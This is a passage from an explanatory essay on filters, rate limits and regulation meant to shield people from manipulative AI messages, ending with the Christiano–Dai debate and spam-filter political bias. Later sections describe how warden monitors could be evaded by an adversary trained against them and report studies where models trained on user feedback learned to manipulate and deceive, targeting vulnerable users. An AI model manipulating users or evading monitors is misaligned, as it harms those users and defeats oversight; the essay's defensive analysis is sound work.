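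A spam folder would suit unsolicited AI messages, but it is awkward for a chatbot because the user is waiting for the reply. Users who check the folder are also exposed to any manipulative messages in it. Someone else could review the messages instead, but they would have to read private conversations, and at a base rate of 0.1 percent they would read about 55 harmless ones for every manipulative one.

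A second AI model could do the review more cheaply. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to rate the rest. If a second model with the same error rates as the first checked everything the first had flagged, the precision at a base rate of 1 percent would rise from 15 to about 77 percent, and the two would still catch 81 percent of manipulative conversations. This assumes the models make independent mistakes, but both could easily flag the same honest but emotional message.

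#### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

The filter could also require more evidence before it takes more drastic action. If $p$ is the probability that a message is manipulative, $H$ is the harm of letting a manipulative message through, and $C$ is the harm of acting against a harmless one, the filter should act when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If blocking a true recall notice does as much harm as letting a false one through, the filter should block only when manipulation is more likely than not. If an unnecessary warning does a twentieth as much harm as a missed manipulation, the filter should warn whenever the probability of manipulation is above about 5 percent. Warnings that are right 15 percent of the time would then be worthwhile, but not those that are right only 2 percent of the time. Designers should include warning fatigue in $C$, since each false alarm makes later warnings a little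 less effective.

This rule needs accurate probabilities, which depend on a base rate that designers mostly don't know. A standard that suits one setting can mislead in another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI models, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of cases and has a precision of at least 70 percent at a base rate of 8 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, a monitor that only just met this standard would have a precision of about 21 percent. An average error rate can also hide false positives that fall mostly on particular groups or political views.

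#### Filtering only high-risk moments

Perhaps the most practical remedy is to run the filter only when a mistake would do serious harm, such as when someone is about to send money to a new recipient. If a person did this twice a month, a filter with a 5 percent false positive rate would raise about one false alarm every ten months. If the same filter checked 30 chatbot replies a day, it would raise about 45 false alarms a month.

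The filter could also reasonably be more intrusive at these moments. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which security dialogs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A short delay before a payment does little harm to an honest recipient, while a payment to a scammer may be impossible to reverse.

The base rate of scams may still be low, because most payments to new recipients are legitimate. The filter would also intervene late in a long scam, when the victim may already trust the scammer more than the warning. And it would do nothing about a companion chatbot that gradually turned someone against their sister, because no single moment in those conversations looks like a high-risk decision.

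## Limiting how many messages AI can send

A rate limit caps how many messages a sender may send, or how long an exchange may run, in a given time. It can work without reading any messages, so nobody has to decide what counts as manipulation, and it raises fewer free-speech objections than a filter that judges content. But because it ignores content, a simple cap treats a pharmacy that needs to warn 5,000 patients about recalled tablets the same as a spammer.

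Volume matters because senders bear so little of the cost of their messages. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) attributes spam to email being very cheap and most of the cost falling on the receiver. AI extends this to messages that used to take human effort. The AI-personalised phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues tested cost about three cents each. AI can also write a romance scammer's replies, which used to take enough labour to limit how many victims the scammer could handle at once.

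### The token bucket

Computer networks often enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. (These tokens are permits to send, not the pieces of words that language models produce.) New tokens arrive at a fixed rate $r$, and the bucket holds at most $b$ of them. Each message spends one token. If the bucket is empty, the message has to wait or the network discards it. In a period of length $t$, a sender can therefore send at most

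$$b + rt$$

messages. Suppose a shop's AI sales assistant gets 10 tokens an hour and has a bucket that holds 50. After a quiet night the bucket is full, so the assistant can write to 50 people at once, and then to one more every six minutes. It can send at most 50 + 240 = 290 messages in the first 24 hours, and would need about 41 days to reach 10,000 people. Someone who writes to 20 people in an afternoon would never notice the limit.

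The designer also has to decide which messages use a token. If every message used one, the cap would interrupt ordinary conversations, so it is probably better to count only the first message to a new person. The designer could also combine the cap with a classifier, so that a message that looks suspicious uses five tokens. A false positive would then slow an honest sender down without blocking the message.

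### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The best evidence on message caps comes from WhatsApp, which once let users forward a message to as many as 256 chats. Rumours about child abductions then spread on the app in India and led to lynchings. WhatsApp tested a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India for six months, then adopted the limit of five everywhere in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019). In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

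WhatsApp says that its earlier limits reduced forwarding by 25 percent globally. Two weeks after the one-chat limit began, the company reported a 70 percent fall in "highly forwarded" messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). These company figures measure forwards, not how many people saw or believed a false message. Gadgets 360 pointed out that users can still copy the text and paste it into any number of chats, so the real fall in circulation was probably smaller than 70 percent.

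An independent simulation by de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, had less encouraging results. They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and mapped which groups shared members. They then modelled a false message as an infection. When the message reaches a group, every member is exposed, and some forward it to as many other groups as the limit allows.

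Lower limits slowed the spread by a factor of about ten, and perhaps by as much as a hundred compared with the original limit of 256. But they didn't stop a highly viral message from reaching the whole network. In one version of the model, with a limit of five and realistic delays between posts, the message reached 60 percent of the Indian users within 200 minutes.

A delay can still be useful, because most content stops circulating quickly. About 80 percent of the images in the data circulated for two days or less. A delay also gives a platform time to respond, and de Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest temporarily restricting suspect users and content. However, someone would then have to judge what is suspect, which a cap was supposed to avoid. The study covers only public groups, where strangers mix, and it predates the one-chat limit, which might work better.

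### Caps on contacting strangers

WhatsApp restricts businesses more directly. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a new business may message up to 250 different people in any 24-hour period. The cap can rise to 2,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, and finally be removed. A business can get to 2,000 by verifying its identity or by sending enough messages with a high quality rating. After that, its cap rises automatically if its quality stays high and it has used at least half of its allowance in the past week.

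This is much like the reputation systems that email providers use. It should work well against a scammer who opens an account and immediately tries to reach a million people, but it is weaker against one who behaves well for a few weeks first.

In October 2025 WhatsApp began testing a monthly cap on unanswered messages, for both individuals and businesses. Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients* explains that every message to someone who hasn't replied counts towards the cap, and that a reply removes the messages sent to that person from the count. WhatsApp had not yet settled on a number, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025).

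The rule is clever because people usually answer their friends and ignore spam, but it also counts replies like "Who is this?" Some scammers already pretend to have texted the wrong number to get such a reply, and an AI could write thousands of different openings designed to do the same. The cap would then penalise dull marketing more than skilful deception.

### Charging for messages

A price can also limit volume, and it lets people send more if a message is worth more to them. But charging real money for every email would be expensive. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton estimated that a one-cent charge would cost $91 billion a year. Researchers therefore looked for a price that would fall mainly on spammers.

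#### Proof of work

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each email. The best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash. The computer runs the recipient's address, the time and a number through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of bits. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation, and the sender can't reuse it for another address.

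The puzzle has to be hard enough to deter spammers but easy enough for everyone else. Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* calculates the necessary difficulty in two ways.

They started with a spammer who buys computers. Running one cost about a dollar a day, and they assumed the spammer wanted another dollar in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, so 2,000 emails would bring in the two dollars. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to keep a computer below 2,000 emails a day.

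But many spammers used hijacked computers. If spammers controlled a million of these and the goal was to reduce spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, each machine could send only 250 spam emails a day. The puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, or almost six minutes.

Both limits were above the average of about 60 legitimate emails a day per computer (excluding mailing lists), but people often send many emails in a short time. Laurie and Clayton studied records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the hourly equivalents of these limits would inconvenience between 5 and 13 percent of legitimate users. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable.

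Other versions avoid charging everyone:

- Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed demanding a puzzle only for messages that a spam filter already suspects.
- Adam Back used Hashcash to reduce false positives, so a stamp could help a legitimate email get through but wasn't compulsory.
- A system called CAMRAM charged only for introductions. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation but warned that it would add many complications.

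Charging for introductions seems the most promising of these for a cognitive firewall, since most people write mainly to people they already know.

#### Attention bonds

In 2004 Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable charge called an attention bond. Before writing to someone, a stranger puts a small sum into escrow. The recipient reads the message and then either takes the money or lets it go back to the sender. People on the recipient's contact list pay nothing.

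This works because senders often know better than any filter whether a message will be welcome. Suppose the bond is 50 cents. A former colleague who loses it 5 percent of the time pays an average of 2.5 cents per message, while a spammer who loses it 90 percent of the time pays 45 cents. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash showed that in some cases recipients would be better off with bonds than with a perfect, free filter, because a bond can compensate them for reading an unwanted message.

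Like a spam button, a bond relies on the recipient recognising a bad message soon after reading it, so someone fooled by a scam will return the scammer's bond.

#### Whether cheap AI changes the sums

AI makes proof of work look even worse, mainly because it can make each message more valuable to the sender. In the test by Czybik and colleagues, people clicked about 2.6 times as often on AI-personalised emails as on generic ones. If sales rose by the same factor, Laurie and Clayton's 43-second puzzle would have to take about 110 seconds.

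Fraud changes the result much more. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 0.003 percent of spam emails led to a sale. If the same share of emails led to a $1,000 theft, each email would be worth three cents, and a spammer would need only 67 a day per computer to earn the two dollars. That is barely more than the 60 that an average honest computer sent, even before any benefit from AI. (Computers are much faster now, but the puzzles could be made harder to match.)

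Bonds work better. An expected loss of 45 cents per message would raise the cost of a click in the phishing experiment from about 30 cents to $4.80. This would ruin a business that sells cheap goods through spam, but not a scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

Honest uses of AI also make a cap harder to set. Someone's AI assistant might ask a dozen plumbers for a quote, so a cap based on how many messages people write by hand could soon be too low. A bond would interfere less with such requests, because most plumbers would presumably welcome them.

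### Counting senders

A cap on each sender works only if the system can tell when two accounts belong to the same operator. With 1,000 accounts, the shop's sales assistant could send 290,000 messages on the first day instead of 290. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, showed that such attacks are almost always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities.

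Fake accounts are often cheap. University of Cambridge researchers reported in 2025 that the text-message verification needed to open one cost an average of about 26 cents in the United States and almost five dollars in Japan. If an account can send 290 messages before the platform closes it, a 26-cent fee adds less than a tenth of a cent to each message. If a new account can write to only five strangers, the fee adds about five cents, which is more than the AI-personalised emails cost to produce. Strict caps on new accounts are therefore much more useful than the same total allowance spread over an account's life.

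WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Engadget. Since October 2025, it has also applied a single messaging limit across all of a business's phone numbers, as Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* explains. A business can no longer raise its limit by adding numbers, but a scammer could still register more businesses. Personhood credentials and sender registries would make additional identities harder to get, although they wouldn't stop someone from hijacking a real person's account.

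A filter could cap the number of messages each person receives instead of counting senders. For example, a phone could accept five messages a day from strangers, however many accounts they came from. But spam could easily use up the limit before a pharmacy's recall notice arrived, so the phone would again need a content filter to select which messages to let through.

### Consent for AI-voice calls in the United States

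A consent rule effectively sets the cap at zero until the recipient agrees to be contacted. The United States has had such a rule for calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" since the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. In February 2024, weeks after the calls that imitated President Biden, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers therefore generally need consent to use an AI-generated voice, and FCC rules require written consent for marketing calls.

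Recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A company that made 10,000 such calls could owe at least $5 million, which should deter any business with assets to lose. The FCC's interpretation became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the act. Still, few judges are likely to decide that an AI voice isn't artificial.

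The rule does little about criminals who are hard to find. Eight months after the ruling, Americans were receiving more robocalls than a year earlier, though many of those calls were legal. People can also consent without much thought, for example by ticking a box on a web form. The rule covers only calls that a business makes, so it doesn't restrict an AI that answers calls from customers.

### Conversations that the user starts

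WhatsApp's business cap has a similar gap, because it does not apply to replies sent within 24 hours of a user's message, according to Insider One's *Messaging Limits for WhatsApp*. This exemption is sensible, since a cap on replies would mostly penalize businesses that many people message. But it means that caps help mainly against mass unsolicited contact, such as bulk scams and swarms of fake accounts, and do little about a persuasive conversation that the user wants.

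A chatbot with millions of users can influence people without contacting any strangers. In the experiment on sponsored books, the persuasive chatbot influenced people's choices in one conversation, and the AI advisers that Jones and colleagues tested changed people's minds in five minutes or less. Any time limit short enough to prevent this would make chatbots almost useless.

Time limits make more sense for harms that build up over long sessions, such as emotional dependence on a companion chatbot. China and California both had rules of this kind in force in December 2026.

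#### China's rules

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer sustained emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or work assistants. Article 18 requires providers to remind users how long they have spent on the service after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but under the full text, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to all users.

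The rules don't force adults to stop. Providers must offer a mode for minors that includes time limits, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. When a user of any age asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly and may not try to prolong it. This requirement would prohibit the manipulative replies to goodbyes that researchers found in companion apps, and is probably more useful against manipulation than the two-hour reminder.

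The fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-made AI characters around the deadline. Some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives. The companies kept their general-purpose assistants, although people can become attached to those too.

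#### California's rules

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is much narrower. It requires a break reminder every three hours, and only for users the operator knows are minors. Laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they focus on acute harms such as suicide and, for minors, on specific tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment.

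#### Whether reminders work

Nobody seems to have published a trial of break reminders in companion chatbots, but evidence from similar products is discouraging. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online casino that showed players a pop-up after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Only 0.67 percent of players stopped after a simple message, and 1.39 percent stopped after a version that also corrected common misconceptions about gambling and compared the player with others.

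Compulsory limits may not do much better. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed about seven billion hours of playtime and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so the analysis could have missed an effect on children. But minors can get around such rules by registering with an adult's details, and Just Security warns that this also works on companion apps.

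Both laws also base their reminders on continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening would never see one, even after hundreds of hours. A weekly total would measure dependence better, although it would miss people who split their time between several apps.

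## Whether filters can keep up with more persuasive AI

Rate limits do little when the user wants the conversation, so a filter has to evaluate what the AI writes. That could get harder as AI becomes more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasiveness with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, who discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Models trained with ten times as much compute were about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. A filter could therefore fall behind a model of the same size trained specifically to persuade.

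The most persuasive AI also made more false claims for a filter to catch. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 checkable claims on average, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. But the errors seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive. A filter that removed every false claim might therefore leave most of the persuasion intact.

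### The parity argument

In April 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems gradually take control from people while everything appears to go well. In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why the people in the story don't go collectively insane as governments and political factions bombard them with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that most people would never see the propaganda, because automated systems would read their messages first and explain the intended effect of each one.

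Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If a manipulator's AI can predict that a message will lead someone into a decision they would reject on reflection, an equally capable filter can make the same prediction and warn that person. The argument is clearest when the manipulator generates many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, since both sides then need only to predict a message's effect.

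Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the reply with the largest predicted effect. A filter could use the same predictor to flag persuasive replies.

Christiano expected defenders to have other advantages too. Attackers usually can't force anyone to read a message. Senders might have to pay a deposit, as with attention bonds, or accept legal liability, so a filter that caught manipulation late or only occasionally would still make manipulation expensive. Even so, Christiano was only moderately optimistic. He thought the problem didn't look especially hard in principle, but that civilisation might fail to cope with it.

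### Correcting a distorted judgement

Christiano also gave a simple model of what a filter could achieve. $X$ is the judgement someone would reach after ideal reflection, $X'$ is the judgement they actually reach, and $X''$ is the filter's best estimate of $X$ from $X'$ and the messages the person received.

Suppose someone is rating an investment fund from 0 to 100, and a broker's AI sends a message that it expects to add 30 points to the rating. The person arrives at 70. A filter with the same information as the AI also expected the 30 points, so it subtracts them and estimates 40. If the AI had sent a message worth 50 points, the person would have arrived at 90, and the filter would still have estimated 40. More generally, if $I$ is everything the sender knows and the filter knows it too, then

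$$E[X'' \mid I] = E[X \mid I]$$

where $E$ means the average to expect given that information. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which message the sender chose, so the sender can't push the filter's estimate in a predictable direction. If the sender could tell that a message would make the estimate too high, the filter could tell as well and would already have lowered it.

This condition is hard to meet, because a broker's AI may have talked to thousands of similar customers. The models that Shen and colleagues tested predicted people's reactions poorly, and filters may too. GPT-4o's predictions were best when the AI had a harmful aim and used personal information about the user, with a correlation of 0.54. All four models did worst when the AI used personal information for a benign aim (0.18 to 0.34). This is mildly encouraging, because accurate predictions matter most in harmful conversations.

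In the model, a manipulator can also do damage without steering the person toward a particular conclusion. A confusing message could make $X'$ almost useless as evidence of what the person would have concluded on reflection, leaving the filter little to base its estimate on.

A message can influence people even if it leaves their estimates right on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation honestly but can choose how to investigate. To win the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates, out of every 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty,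 which is just enough for the judge to convict all of them, or 60 percent of all defendants. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30 percent.

An AI could influence a user in a similar way by choosing which true facts to mention. In *bayesian persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli applies this model to persuasive AI, but expects that listing the possible states of the world, which the model requires, would be practically impossible in most cases.

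### Wei Dai's objections

Dai was most worried about conversations that look like ordinary discussions of philosophy or morality but that an AI has optimised to lead to a particular conclusion. A filter can check a claim about a fund's fees against the fund's documents, but there is no agreed way to check whether a moral argument is sound. Both the reader and the filter could therefore miss an error in one. Even the sender needn't know where the error is for the argument to persuade.

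The parity argument has a serious gap. A filter as capable as the persuading AI could predict that a bad argument would change the reader's mind, but to tell that argument apart from a good one, the filter would also need to be better at philosophy.

Dai also considered a filter that learns what a person would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that an AI has manipulated them. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion and wanted to tell Christiano, Dai's own AI might warn that the message would make Christiano's filter more likely to treat Dai as manipulated. People might then say only what filters would predict, and moral progress would depend more on those predictions than on human thought. A filter trained on the opinions of 1750 might well have flagged an early argument against slavery. Mistakes in the filters could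 also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a correction might look like an attacker.

Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader rather than by whether its sender was compromised. But he accepted that for moral discussions his proposal would look a lot like the one Dai described. He suggested that people could postpone the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period was over, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. His main concern was that people would keep arguing online and order their AIs not to protect them.

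Postponing moral questions seems unrealistic, since voters and lawmakers have to settle them all the time. The pressure to conform would be much weaker if filters screened only AI-generated messages and added warnings instead of blocking them. Someone with an unpopular idea could still explain it to a friend.

### Picking the best of 20 messages

Christiano also conceded that the filter has no access to the messages the sender discarded. It can identify the more persuasive of two messages, but it can't easily determine whether the sender picked an unusually persuasive one or whether honest discussion would have led to the same conclusion.

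Suppose an AI selling a fund writes 20 plausible replies at each turn and sends the one that will most raise the reader's opinion of the fund. The standard deviation measures how much the replies' effects on that opinion typically differ from their average. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 replies is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the average reply.

One such message looks ordinary, since about 3 percent of honest replies would be at least as persuasive. No single message can be much evidence of this selection, because picking the best of 20 makes any particular message at most 20 times as likely as it would be from an honest sender. If one sender in 1,000 did this, even the most suspicious message would have less than a 2 percent chance of coming from one of them.

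Over ten messages, however, the effects add up to an average of 18.7 standard deviations above the honest average, while the total for ten honest messages typically varies by only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the effects are independent, fewer than one honest conversation in 500 million would reach that total.

But this works only if the filter has an accurate estimate of how honest replies would have moved the reader. If the fund is excellent, honest replies would also have raised the reader's opinion a lot. Suppose the filter's uncertainty about the average honest effect is as large as the typical difference between replies. The total for ten honest messages could then vary by $\sqrt{10 + 100}$, or about 10.5, and 18.7 would no longer stand out.

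| Messages | Average total when the sender selects | Chance of this from an honest sender, honest average known | Chance of this from an honest sender, honest average uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 18.7 | Less than 1 in 500 million | 3.7% |
| 100 | 187 | Practically zero | 3.2% |

When it is uncertain how much honest replies favour the fund on average, checking a hundred messages instead of ten barely helps. The extra messages give better evidence that the replies favour the fund, but not that honest replies would have favoured it less. Unusual consistency would still be a clue to selection, because the best of 20 replies varies only about half as much as an ordinary reply.

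A filter could estimate the honest average by writing its own honest replies to the same question and predicting their effects. This should work fairly well for a fund, whose fees and past returns are public. Christiano thought the problem would arise mainly when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the reader and the filter don't. Such cases are probably common in politics and ethics. A filter inside the AI provider's service could do better if the provider's system generated the 20 replies, because it could see the 19 that the AI discarded.

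Real senders predict effects imperfectly, which helps the filter. If a sender's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the true effects, the best overall figure that Shen and colleagues found, each chosen message would move the reader by only about 0.86 standard deviations on average. A filter with the same prediction model would still see scores 1.87 standard deviations above average. The selection would be as visible as before but do less than half the damage. (The correlation comes from comparing different people's conversations, so it is only a rough guide to how well an AI could compare replies to one person.)

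In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, selection had a modest effect. Picking from at least 12 replies at each turn made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Picking from 20 made the most advanced models only 0.8 points more persuasive, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. All the replies came from models that were already trying to persuade, so these figures don't measure how far selected messages would differ from honest ones. With the open models, selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, far too little for a filter to detect in one conversation.

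Selected evidence can even help a reader who knows it was selected. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that when evidence is normally distributed, someone who knows they are seeing the best of many results can learn more from it than from a random result, because the best results vary less. With some other distributions, they learn less. But people may not correct for selection. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on a related model, the people who evaluated selected evidence departed significantly from the theory's predictions, and the researchers who presented the evidence always benefited from being able to manipulate it.

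### Why success with weak monitors doesn't settle the question

The warden simulations suggest that a filter may not need to be as strong as the adversary, since a monitor as weak as the model it protected did nearly as well as one that matched the adversary. Wachowiak and colleagues also compared small wardens from seven model families against adversaries that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping adversaries with leaving honest requests alone.

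This is good evidence of how current models manipulate people when simply given a hidden goal. Much of the manipulation was easy to recognise. For example, the broker kept pushing a worse fund after the participant had correctly calculated that another was better. The warden could see that calculation, so it could spot the manipulation without being as persuasive as the broker or better at finance.

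The tests are much weaker evidence about a determined opponent, because the adversary wasn't trying to get past the warden. An adversary trained against a filter would learn to use the forms of influence the filter misses. The closest evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. The researchers used other language models as judges to remove problematic outputs during training. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

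Those models are old, and the judges were part of the training instead of protecting a user afterwards. A better test would train an adversary against a warden, retrain the warden on the adversary's new messages, and repeat this several times before testing both with people. It should include some questions without a clear right answer, since all four decisions in the warden's human study had a better option that the warden could in principle identify.

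### Influence passed on through other people

People also get many of their beliefs from friends and relatives, whose messages a cognitive firewall doesn't screen. Dai's example was an AI that converts one person to an ideology so that they will spread it to their friends. Suppose an AI like this persuades one in ten of the people it talks to, and it talks to all ten friends of someone who has a perfect filter. If the friends decide independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them adopts the ideology. If five of the friends also have perfect filters, the chance falls to 41 percent.

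A friend's message is very hard to filter. The friend wrote it, believes it and has no hidden goal, so neither its source nor its intent looks suspicious. The user may also trust the friend more than any chatbot.

Christiano recognised that other people's opinions complicate his model. They are evidence about what someone would conclude on reflection, but an attacker may know more about those people than the filter does. If five colleagues recommend the same fund, a user would reasonably count that as five opinions, even though it is closer to one if they all got the idea from the same chatbot. The chatbot's operator could discover the shared source, but a filter on the user's phone probably couldn't.

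The filter could screen messages from people too, but it would then have to judge whether a friend had changed their mind for good reasons, which is what Dai feared. It would probably do better to deliver the friend's message unchanged and tell the user about the campaign, for example "Several chatbots have been recommending this fund since March." The filter would need information from many users to do this, as it would to find a hidden goal across conversations.

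### When the filter becomes a persuader

In Christiano's model, the filter can estimate that someone would have rated the fund at 40, but the person still rates it at 70. To change the decision, the filter has to convince them that their own judgement is wrong. A filter that gives effective advice is therefore also persuading the user, and it is unusually well placed to do so because it reads their conversations and advises them just before a decision.

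The warden experiment showed that this influence can do harm, since warnings about an honest AI led some people to make worse choices. Wachowiak and colleagues also point out that a warden could be more suspicious of some value systems or demographic groups than others. They don't yet know whether people responded to the advice, the alert itself, or just the warden's presence. If its presence alone made people more cautious, even a filter that gave no alerts would affect their decisions.

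A company could make this worse by training its filter on users' ratings, an obvious source of data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models rewarded for good feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A filter trained this way might learn to frighten anxious users into relying on it, and an audit with typical users could easily miss the problem.

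Anyone who controlled or stole a filter that predicts belief change well could also use it to choose more manipulative messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their predictor to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

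A second filter could monitor the first, but the user would need a reason to trust that one too, and two filters built on the same model would probably make similar mistakes. It would help more if filters gave reasons that users could check. For example, a filter could warn that a fund charges twice as much as its rival, which the user can confirm by looking up the fees, instead of only calling the broker untrustworthy.

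## Censorship and who sets the rules

Because a filter can influence the people it protects, it matters who writes its rules. Critics worry most about governments doing so.

Suppose a law requires every phone and chatbot to include a cognitive firewall, and an agency keeps the list of manipulative techniques. Before an election, the opposition uses AI to tell voters that a planned tax will ruin their pensions and that Thursday is their last chance to stop it. The message appeals to fear and urgency, so the agency can truthfully cite its list when it blocks it. The government's own messages about crime use the same techniques, but the agency is slower to review them. Voters don't complain, because they never see the blocked message. Abuse would be hard to prove, since even annotators acting in good faith often disagree about labels such as guilt-tripping. Whoever wins the election could then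 use the system in the same way.

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 100,000 US campaign emails, which found that manipulative tactics such as sensationalism, urgency and obscured sender names were the norm. A neutral agency would therefore have to flag much of what both parties send. If the agency were biased, it could target the side it disliked and always find a genuine violation to cite.

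The danger depends on who controls the filter:

| Arrangement | Who defines manipulation | A dissatisfied user's way out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses a filter | The user, or a supplier the user picks | Switch filters or turn it off | People screen out whatever challenges them |
| A company imposes one | The AI provider, phone maker or platform | Leave the service | A hidden bias affects millions of people |
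| A state requires one | A legislature or an agency | Vote, sue or evade it | Officials use it against opponents |

In practice these arrangements overlap. With email, companies have imposed filters that users can adjust, and governments have pressured companies without passing laws.

### Political bias in spam filters

Iqbal and colleagues opened 102 email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for emails from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates in the 2020 US election. From July to November, the accounts received 318,108 emails. The researchers left 66 of the accounts untouched to see how the filters behaved by default.

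In these accounts, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of Republican emails as spam but 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. The other two services, Outlook and Yahoo, marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8 percent for Democratic emails and 75.4 percent for Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test whether users could train the filter. Reading every email made almost no difference, but Gmail responded strongly when they moved emails between folders:

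| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% |

Outlook's and Yahoo's spam filters barely changed when the researchers moved emails out of the spam folder, so users who disagreed with those filters could do little to change them that way.

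The parties' emails might have differed in style or subject, so Iqbal and colleagues also compared emails of similar length, readability and number of links and, separately, emails on similar topics. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points. They concluded that a sender's political affiliation appears to play some role.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison left out how often other users had reported each sender. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reports that Google objected that past user behaviour is the most important factor in its filter. Iqbal and colleagues accept that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and they saw no reason to suspect a deliberate attempt to influence voters. One of them, Muhammad Shahzad, later disputed Republican claims that the study had found such an attempt, according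 to MediaPost.

An unintended bias can still affect an election. A cognitive firewall that learned from user reports could develop such a bias in the same way, especially if one party's supporters organised false reports.

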